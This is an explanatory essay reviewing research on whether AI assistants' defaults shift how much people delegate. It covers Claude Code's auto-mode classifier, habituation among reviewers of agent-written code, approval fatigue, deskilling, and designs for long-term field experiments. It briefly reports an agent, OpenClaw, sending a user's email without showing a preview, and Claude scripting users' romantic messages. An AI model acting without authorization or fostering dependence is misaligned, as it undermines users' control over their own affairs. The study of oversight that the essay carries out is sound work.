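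On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. The main argument for the change is that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, which is a reason to prefer it to an inattentive reviewer whether or not users want to delegate more. But the change affects how to interpret later usage records, because users previously had to change a setting to get automatic approval and now get it unless they change one.

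Lost ability seems unlikely to be the main reason some people delegate more than others. In the sessions from October to April, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction from users rated as experts, compared with five for novices. But expertise meant command of the problem, and a model rated it from the same transcripts, partly by how precise the instructions were. A developer could keep that command and still lose the ability to write the code herself, and none of these records include unaided work.

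### Reviewers of AI-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 reviewers on the code-hosting site GitHub who decide whether AI-written code gets into shared software. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues divided them into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time of each review.

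| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews ending in approval | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews requesting changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

When they split each reviewer's record into an earlier and a later half, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This difference is smaller because the halves include more than the extremes. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

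In January 2025, reviewers in these software projects approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of those written by humans. By June, they approved about 39% of agents' changes and 29.1% of human-written ones, so they hadn't become more lenient in general. Agents' changes also hadn't become smaller, which makes it less likely that reviewers approved more of them because the changes had become easier to check.

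Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good. They may have been overloaded, so that requests waited longer and eventually got approved. Or they may have become habituated and inspected less after many uneventful reviews. The typical wait for a review did rise from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time when nobody was looking at the code.

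Yu and colleagues favour habituation, probably combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because comments usually point out something to fix, so better code gets fewer comments even from a reviewer who reads every line. Approvals and comments also depend on the same judgment of the code, so one would expect them to move in opposite directions.

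Yu and colleagues could not tell whether rising approval was justified because they had no measurement of code quality. All four main agents received updates during 2025. If their code improved, rising approval was at least partly correct, and the comparison with human-written code would still look as it does. The human-written changes may also have become harder to approve if developers were giving their routine changes to agents. It would help to count defects later found in approved code, or to plant errors of constant difficulty, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

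Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and found that approval changed with experience. But each reviewer gains experience as the months pass and the agents improve, so statistics can separate the two only roughly. None of the three explanations requires reviewers to want to delegate more than before, since a reviewer can approve quickly while wishing she had time to read the code.

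### Doctors after routine use of AI

Unlike either set of programming records, a study of colonoscopies shows what people can do without AI, because the doctors still performed some of the examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

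The detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4% before the AI system was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this drop. The study compared 795 colonoscopies before the introduction with 648 after it, performed by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

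The design was stronger in one respect than that of most observational studies, because once the system was in use, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, so doctors weren't keeping the AI for certain patients. But examinations weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after the system was introduced, and there were no centres without AI for comparison. Anything else that changed that winter, such as the mix of patients, could have contributed to the drop, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. One of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

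If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have come to expect its help rather than lost a skill. The study lasted about half a year, which seems a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 procedures to forget how to recognize a polyp. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused when they had to decide without AI. This kind of dependence might disappear once a doctor knew that no help was coming for the rest of the year, while deskilling would take longer to reverse. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the same doctors again after some months without AI.

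The result supports the claim that routine help can worsen experienced people's unaided work, which is one part of the account in which lost ability drives delegation. It doesn't test the rest of that account, because the doctors didn't choose which examinations to do with AI. There is therefore no measure of whether those whose detection fell most came to want the system more.

### Delegation in ordinary conversations

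People also hand over personal decisions, where the main worry is that the result won't reflect their values. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that shows the researchers summaries instead of the conversations. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. For example, someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by being unable to navigate by the stars.

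Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe type, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. The pattern closest to a delegation default is complete scripting. Some users asked Claude to write every message in a romantic relationship, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and appeared to send them with little or no change. Claude supplied the wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

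Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later expressed regret in the conversation, with comments such as "it wasn't me". People give ratings during or soon after the exchange, but regret may depend on how the recipient responds. An assistant that treated high ratings as proof that a user wants her personal messages written for her would miss any regret she never reported.

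The regret is evidence that some of these users were not acting on a settled preference. But the share of users who expressed regret is unknown and may be small, and those who were happy with the result had less reason to report it. People who regret a message may also blame the assistant for it even if they wanted it at the time.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. To protect privacy, the analysis treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow one person from asking for advice to asking for a script. Detecting a change in what a person wants would require at least that.

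### What people say they want to hand over

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly what they want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine tasks, drawn at random from 45 and covering nine areas of life, such as travel, health and personal finance. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

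In 15.0% of the answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16.0% they wanted it to do none. The rest were spread fairly evenly in between. People most often wanted complete automation for communication (25.3% of answers). They wanted it least often for mental health and emotional support (10.0%), where 31.8% of answers favored no automation. So a single default for all of a person's tasks would suit very few people.

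The survey also gives some evidence on why people want to delegate:

- **Trust.** A one-point increase in trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with a preference for automation that was 0.47 points higher, also on a five-point scale.
- **Earlier use.** People who had already used AI for a task scored 0.16 points higher than those who hadn't, when trust and other factors were equal.
- **Fulfilment.** People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it.

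The association with trust is consistent with people delegating because they have learned that a tool is good, although people who like delegating might also report more trust. The figure for earlier use is more relevant to the loop because it excludes any effect that works through trust. Using AI for a task could make people want to hand over more of it, or people who never wanted to do the task could have been the first to try AI on it. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone only once, so their data fit both explanations.

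People also described how they would want the AI to do each task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many want it to do much of the work while they keep final authority. But only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Nobody asked people specifically about approval, so leaving it out of the other 91.2% of descriptions doesn't mean they agreed to go without it.

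People's answers may change after they watch an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send email. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview. The students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 out of 5 for this task, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. They also trusted the agent least on the email task.

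Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret": regret that the agent acted without authorization, even if it did the work well. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review first. The consultant whose assistant starts sending scheduling replies for her might feel the same, even if she would have approved every one.

All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation, but the question had asked what was most confusing or risky about the task, which invites complaints. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70, so its quality may have contributed to the complaints. High stakes alone didn't produce the reaction. The students had little wish to be asked first when the agent checked which file was ready to submit for a grade, presumably because they could look at the answer before acting on it. The session took about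 45 minutes, too short to tell whether they would still want a preview after the agent had sent many emails.

### Surveys about dependence and thinking

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. Having experience with AI did not protect them from this. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which routine use weakens intellectual habits, which then leads to more reliance on AI.

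That cycle resembles the explanation that people delegate more because they have lost ability, but a survey at one point in time can't test it. Students who never liked to think hard about coursework already had more reason to use AI. The statistical model assumes that trust leads to use and use leads to disengagement, so it estimates the strength of those links but doesn't show their direction.

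Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show what came first. In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) describes a survey in which Zhu and colleagues (2026) questioned people three times. They distinguished dependent offloading, in which the AI takes over the lead in thinking, from autonomous offloading, in which the person keeps it. But they measured outcomes by people's own impressions of their thinking, and they present the results as associations, not proof of lost ability. Even if people became dependent before they felt less capable, a new job or a heavier workload could have caused both.

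Feeling less capable can still lead people to delegate. If the consultant wrongly believes that her letters have got worse, she may hand them over. A withdrawal test would then find no loss of skill, and showing her the results might be enough to restore her confidence.

Ru adds that people can change how they use AI without changing how much they use it. After a serious error, someone might ask the AI as many questions as before but check every answer against a source. Usage logs that only count requests would not show this change.

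### Comparing what people say with what they do

The gap between stated and observed delegation is largest for attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two studies involved different people and conditions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

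A third of the practitioners admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read none of the agent's output and only test that it worked. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that an assistant shouldn't treat it alone as a wish to automate the same decision in future.

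The students wanted OpenClaw to ask before it sent an email, while Claude Code's users approve almost every request. Participants in Yan's permission study mostly chose "ask" in advance and then mostly approved the requests. A person can approve 97% of requests and still be right to want to be asked. Suppose the other 3% are unwanted and checking each request properly takes ten seconds. Checking 100 requests then takes about 17 minutes and prevents three mistakes, which is worthwhile if each mistake would take more than about six minutes to put right.

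The calculation assumes that she reads the requests. If she catches only one unwanted request in ten, each mistake has to do about ten times as much harm for the questions to be worth her time. If she hardly reads them, being asked gives her a feeling of control but little protection. She might do better with an automatic check, as Anthropic argues, or with fewer questions about more important things. In the practitioners' survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, so they may save their attention for the cases that matter most.

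A stated preference isn't necessarily the true one. People answer surveys without experiencing the interruptions, and some who say they want to approve everything would change their minds within a day. But the clicks in usage records come from people who are tired or in a hurry. When the two kinds of evidence disagree, a developer has a reason to ask the user again at a quiet moment, and no good reason to rely on the clicks alone.

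### Who stays, and what changes around them

Delegation can rise in a usage record even if no one changes their behaviour. The February analysis compared new users of Claude Code with people who had used it for about 750 sessions, and people who dislike handing work over may stop using it before then. Suppose 100 people start, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, automatic approval among them is 12/28, or 43%. That would reproduce the reported rise from about 20% to over 40%.

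This is survivorship bias, and the code-review study avoids only part of it. It compares each reviewer's early reviews with the same person's later ones, so new arrivals can't produce the trend. But it covers only 400 of the 2,494 reviewers in the data, and a reviewer who lost patience with AI-written code after five attempts isn't among them. The surveys have a related problem. Wheeler and colleagues included only people who had used AI, and 61.9% of them had a positive attitude towards it.

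The tools also improve. Anthropic reports that success rates rose between October 2025 and April 2026, both for people in software jobs and for others. A user who was always willing to delegate to a competent assistant will delegate more once the assistant becomes competent. This differs from learning that a tool was reliable all along, because the tool itself has changed. Comparing new and experienced users of the same model in the same week would remove the effect of improvement, but survivorship bias would remain.

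The mix of work changes too. Over the same months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Suppose the consultant always delegates 60% of her scheduling replies and 20% of her letters. If scheduling grows from 20% to 60% of her mail, her overall delegation rate rises from 28% to 44%, even though she delegates each kind of message at the same rate as before.

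Even a record without these problems would not isolate the effect of a forecast. Before August 2026, Claude Code gave every new user the same default, and the classifier in auto mode assesses an action's risk, not the user's preference for delegating. The GitHub reviewers and the Polish doctors had no forecast of their own preferences to respond to, and the survey respondents answered questions about imagined tasks. To estimate a forecast's effect, researchers would have to give similar people different forecasts, or none, and compare what they later choose and want.

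Anthropic's change of default could be used to measure the effect of a default that is the same for everyone. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on August 14, while enterprise customers still had to opt in for a time. Suppose automatic approval then rose by 40 percentage points on team plans and by 5 on enterprise plans. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the default would account for about 35 points of the rise on team plans. This comparison would not show whether users had come to want automatic approval. Testing that would require restoring the old default for some of them.

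## Field experiments that detect lasting change, and defaults that limit it

Restoring the old default for some of Claude Code's users would be a withdrawal test on a live product. Internet companies have run similar tests for more than a decade, mostly on advertising. These tests build on the A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users version A of a product and others version B. If only version B has a predicted default, users of B will probably delegate more, because the default influences each choice while it is on, and perhaps also because it has changed the users in ways that would outlast it. Running the test for longer gives lasting changes more time to develop but doesn't separate them from the immediate influence.

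### Giving everyone the same version afterwards

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads after seeing too many, or too many bad ones. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why an ordinary A/B test couldn't measure this. The lasting effect was often much smaller than the immediate one, so a small seasonal change in the immediate effect could hide it, even after statistical corrections.

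The team solved it by adding a "post-period", in which all users saw the same amount of advertising after some months of seeing different amounts in separate groups. Any remaining difference in how readily the groups clicked on ads had to come from what they had seen before. The team also used a similar period before the test to check that the groups had started out alike.

A post-period gives no results until the test ends, so the team also designed a comparison that works during the test. One group sees version B every day. Each day, the company also shows version B for one day only to a new group from a large pool that normally sees version A. Both groups see the same version on any given day, so a difference in their behaviour reflects what they saw before. Across ten changes to the ad system, users' readiness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential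 curve.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on drove these changes. Google used the results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and the business. They also found that changes to the page's look were much harder to model than changes to the ads. A delegation default is closer to a change in the page, so a company probably couldn't predict its lasting effect from tests of other defaults.

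Google's studies typically lasted about three months, which may be too short. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora into nine groups, each with a different amount of advertising, for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

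Companies also keep "holdout" groups, which get none of the changes being tested, to measure the combined effect of those changes over time (Collis, *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*). Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of ads since 2013. A similar group without predicted defaults would allow a comparison long enough to detect a lasting shift.

### Habits that outlast an incentive

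Tracking behavior after a treatment ends can also measure habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. For three weeks, a random quarter of the participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the three weeks afterwards, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

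About a third of the effect therefore outlasted the payments at first, and about a fifth was left in the second period. Allcott and colleagues model this with a "habit stock" *s*, which makes further use more attractive. If *x* is use in the current period, the stock in the next period is

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *ρ*(*s<sub>t</sub>* + *x<sub>t</sub>*),

where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. Use adds to the habit, and the habit fades when use falls. The measured effect shrank by 37% between the two periods after the payments. If it went on shrinking at that rate, only about 2 of the 12 minutes would be left after another 12 weeks. A habit of delegating might fade in the same way, but a lost skill need not come back by itself.

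Participants foresaw the effect of habit and predicted fairly accurately how much they would use the apps after the payments. Yet those who knew three weeks ahead that they would be paid hardly cut down in advance, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. Their response was 12% of what the model predicts for people who take habit fully into account. The consultant might similarly know that she will get used to automatic sending and still ignore this when she turns it on, so a warning alone may do little.

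### When removal shows nothing

An experiment that removes a system can miss a change the system caused. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

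Gauthier and colleagues explain part of this asymmetry by noting that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following those accounts after it was turned off. However, the two results come from different groups of users. The algorithmic feed was X's default, and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological one, so those participants may have been easier or harder to influence than the rest.

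If researchers only removed a predicted default from established users, they could find no change in what those users chose and wrongly conclude that the default had never affected them. They also need to study people who have never had the default, and to check what makes an effect last. The consultant may have written standing rules for her assistant or promised her clients instant answers, and both would still be in place after the default was removed. Resetting the standing rules for a random half of participants would show how much of the effect depended on those rules.

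### Measuring the power to change behaviour

These experiments test particular changes. A regulator might also want to know how far a company could move its users if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as

*P* = the maximum, over all actions *f* open to the firm, of the average expected distance between *z*(*u*) and *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*).

Here *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*) is what she would do if the firm took action *f*, and the average is over all users. Performative power, *P*, limits how much a firm can gain by steering users, and if *P* is zero the firm gains nothing. Hardt and colleagues prove that the error of an ordinary retrained model exceeds that of the performative optimum by at most 4*LP*, where *L* measures how quickly the loss changes as the data change.

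In their simplified market model, a firm has the most power when it is a monopolist and can tailor its decisions to each person, while two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can have none. Predicted defaults are tailored to each person, and an assistant that has learned a user's history is hard to replace, so we would expect assistants to have considerable power over delegation.

Nobody can test every action open to a firm, but the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on *P*. Hardt and colleagues take their example from an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an ad in the first position instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per impression, an increase of about 21% over the second position's average of about 0.023. This is a lower bound on the search engine's power only if one user's clicks don't depend on which ads other users see.

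Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, later measured directly how a search result's position affects its clicks. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and by 66% when ads or shopping boxes also appeared.

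A large effect gives a company little power if it applies to few decisions. The survey *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving when the site is one of the top two results. If moving the site down loses an average of about 53% of those visits, Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). Similarly, a default that raised delegation by 30 percentage points on half of the consultant's messages would raise her overall rate by 15 points.

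The extension randomly picked a new arrangement for every search, so each participant saw all of them, and the experiment measured only immediate effects. But the definition of performative power allows any outcome. For delegation, *z* could be what people choose when the assistant asks them some weeks after the default has ended. That would measure a company's power to cause lasting change, but not harm, which Hardt and colleagues treat as a separate question.

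### Experiments without the company's help

Showing fewer ads turned out to be good for business, so Google had a reason to act on its findings. The maker of an assistant may have the opposite incentive, because users who can't manage without the assistant are less likely to cancel. Independent experiments would therefore be valuable, and researchers have shown that large ones are possible.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X without the platforms' involvement. Their browser extension intercepted posts before the user saw them and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered or removed some and added others. The study covered 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. On average, the new rankings reduced a measure of hostility between party supporters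 by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X.

Stray and colleagues think they measured settled effects, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But the new rankings were still running at the final survey, so the study shows what happens if a platform keeps such a ranking, not whether people's attitudes would stay changed without it. Survey responses also fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 3,739 at the last survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that drop-out differed between groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones.

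*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to such experiments, explains that a browser extension can change what a website displays and insert survey questions, but can't easily change the experience of whole groups of people together. This limit matters for delegation because a user's dependence may come partly from clients and colleagues who have got used to fast replies.

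Researchers could use a browser extension to add a confirmation step to a browser-based email assistant, or to remove a preselected option. The extension couldn't intercept messages that the assistant sends from the company's servers. To study those, researchers could follow Gauthier and colleagues and pay people to keep the assistant on a randomly chosen setting. If the product didn't offer both settings being compared, they would have to build their own assistant.

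### A three-group test for delegation

No published experiment has yet tested whether a predicted delegation default causes lasting change. A suitable design would randomly assign people who have never had such a default to three groups for six months. The first group gets the predicted default. The second uses the same assistant, but it asks them about each task with nothing preselected. The third is also asked each time, and regularly sees how well the assistant would have handled a sample of their own messages. After the six months, the assistant asks everyone about each task. The figures below are invented.

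| Group | Share delegated at the end of six months | Share delegated when everyone is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default | 60% | 42% |
| Asked each time | 30% | 30% |
| Asked each time and shown the assistant's record | 36% | 36% |

With the default on, the first group delegates 30 points more than the second. Removing the default eliminates 18 points of that difference, and the other 12 persist. An ordinary A/B test would have measured only the 30-point difference.

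The third group had no default, but information about the assistant's reliability raised its members' delegation by 6 points. So up to 6 of the 12 points may come from learning, if the third group learned at least as much about the assistant as the first group did by using it. The rest would then come from habit, lost skill, changed taste or rearranged work. This division is approximate because the causes can interact. For example, someone whose writing has got worse may respond more strongly to news that the assistant writes well.

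A skill test can help explain the remaining 6 points. At the start and again in the post-period, everyone would write several difficult letters without AI, and graders who didn't know which group each writer was in would score them for quality and speed. If the first group had become slower or worse than the others, deskilling could explain some of the 6 points, and the practice experiment described earlier could test whether it did. If the groups performed equally well on both measures, habit, taste or changed circumstances would be more likely explanations.

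The post-period should last several months, with measurements throughout. If the 12 points faded as fast as the phone habit did, about 2 would be left after 12 weeks. If all 12 were still there, a fading habit would explain them poorly.

Google's one-day comparison could show the shift earlier. Suppose some members of the second group get the default for one day and delegate 48% of their tasks, while the first group delegates 60%. The 12-point difference would reflect the first group's months with the default. This works only if both groups have the same presets that day. A predicted default is based on each user's history, so the assistant would preset delegation more often for the first group unless the researchers fixed the presets in advance. People would also notice an assistant that suddenly started sending their mail, which makes this comparison less reliable for delegation than for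 ads.

The experiment would need about 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference in delegation rates, if individual rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If the share of people who completed the final skill test was as low as the share who completed the last survey in Stray and colleagues' study, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,700 people to end up with 810 across the three groups.

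Some people in the second group will turn the default on. The researchers should still count them in their assigned group, as Gauthier and colleagues did. Otherwise the people most eager to delegate would drop out of the comparison, and the default would seem to have a larger effect than it does. A small fourth group with no assistant would also be useful, because even the second group delegates 30% of its tasks and so gets less practice than people working alone.

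### Defaults that limit the shift

A developer can design defaults more carefully without waiting for such an experiment. Unlike the training penalty tested in simulations, simpler measures don't require a model of how users change.

One option is to train the forecast only on choices that users made without a default. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn against treating repeated selections as proof of an independent preference. Choices made with nothing preselected are at least free of the default's immediate influence. In the consultant's case, the forecast would stay at 30% instead of climbing to 60%.

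However, she would still delegate 45% of her replies under a 30% forecast. In the example with memory, her underlying rate would still grow, but by 5% per period instead of 10%, reaching 38% after five periods instead of 48%. The measure therefore slows the loop without stopping it. It also requires the developer to discard most of the data and keep asking some questions, though a few answers may help a great deal, as they did in Wu and colleagues' permission study. Nobody has tested this kind of training in a live assistant.

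Those choices could come from a randomly selected share of users whom the assistant always asks. This group would also serve as a holdout, and evidence from Google, Pandora and Facebook shows that companies can run such comparisons for months or years. A holdout by itself only detects a shift. To limit one, the company would have to commit in advance to a rule, such as suspending a default if users who have had it delegate over 10 points more than the holdout when both are asked. People in the holdout bear most of the burden, because they miss out on convenience that others enjoy. Rotating them every few weeks would be fairer, but it would prevent the long-term comparison.

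Defaults could also expire. After three months, say, the assistant would go back to asking the user first for a few weeks, and then the user would decide whether to turn automatic handling on again. Automatic handling would no longer continue indefinitely just because the user did nothing, and each expiry would be a small withdrawal test. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that habits weaken during a break, but Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that some effects survive one, and an expiry wouldn't restore a lost skill.

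Expiry can hurt people who want the default but overlook the reminder. If 60 of 100 users want to keep it and a quarter of those don't respond, 15 lose help they wanted. The harm is small if the assistant goes back to asking permission, and much larger if it stops answering mail. Users may also click a single "Keep this setting?" button automatically, as they do with other permission requests. It would be better to ask after they have handled some of the tasks themselves again.

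Under active choice, the assistant has no default until the user picks one for each kind of task. Wheeler and colleagues propose settings that let people delegate work but specify points where the agent needs their approval. These settings can differ between stages of a task. For example, the consultant could let the assistant draft and send scheduling replies but have it ask before agreeing to a new deadline.

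Active choice gives much better evidence of what someone wants than silence does, but it isn't neutral. In Donkers and colleagues' experiment, actively choosing a hotel made people more likely to pick a luxury car. Choosing to delegate scheduling might similarly make the consultant see herself as someone who delegates. Active choice also takes time to set up, and new users have to choose before they know how good the assistant is, so it would help to ask them again after a month.

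The last measure is scheduled unaided practice, in which the user does a fixed share of tasks alone. It targets deskilling directly and lets her regularly check what she can still do. If the consultant has 20 letters a month and writes one in ten herself, taking 30 minutes for each instead of the 12 she would spend checking a draft, practice adds 36 minutes to her work each month. Practice makes sense for difficult letters but makes very little sense for setting meeting times.

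The evidence that practice maintains skill is indirect. It comes mainly from students, in the school mathematics experiment and the classroom studies of calculators, and doesn't show that writing one letter in ten is enough to maintain an experienced writer's skill. Practice also wouldn't do much about a change in her taste, although it might remind her that she liked writing.

### Fatigue and paternalism

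Most of these measures involve asking people more often, which risks the approval fatigue seen among Claude Code's testers, but a developer can ask about only a random sample of messages. If the consultant gets 40 messages a day and the assistant asks about a random 5% of them, she answers two questions a day. After ten working weeks, the developer has 100 answers, enough to estimate a delegation rate of 30% to within about 9 points either way. That is too slow to track one person closely, but a thousand users would supply 2,000 answers a day, which is plenty for tracking them as a group.

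Fatigue is a more serious problem for the three-group test, because its second group answers questions about every task for months. If people in that group started saying yes automatically, their delegation rate would rise, and the default's lasting effect would look smaller than it was. The researchers could check for this by occasionally showing all the groups an obviously bad draft in the post-period and blocking it if anyone approved it. They could also limit the experiment to a few kinds of message.

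The other objection is that these measures withhold help from adults who want it. If the consultant is tired of writing letters, a developer has no obvious right to make her practise. An experiment can't settle the earlier dispute about which of her preferences should count. Li and colleagues also note that people often seek advice in order to change, so change isn't harmful in itself. In the three-group test, up to half of the lasting shift may come from people learning that the assistant is good.

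Allcott and colleagues provide some evidence that people can welcome limits on themselves. They gave a random 60% of participants an optional tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to the limits took effect only from the next day. The tool reduced use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and 78% of those who had it set limits that restricted their use and kept using them to the end. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

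Participants set those limits themselves, and about 4% permanently opted out of them. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Many people think they use social media too much, but few would say the same about help with email. The result therefore supports offering people expiring defaults and practice schedules much more than it supports imposing them.

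Asking a user what she wants is also less paternalistic than acting on a forecast of it. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to ask at first, let her try automatic handling for a limited time, and then go back to asking for a few weeks before she can make automatic handling permanent for any kind of task. She could still choose to delegate every letter, and the developer would have a record that she made that choice when the assistant wasn't already doing the work.
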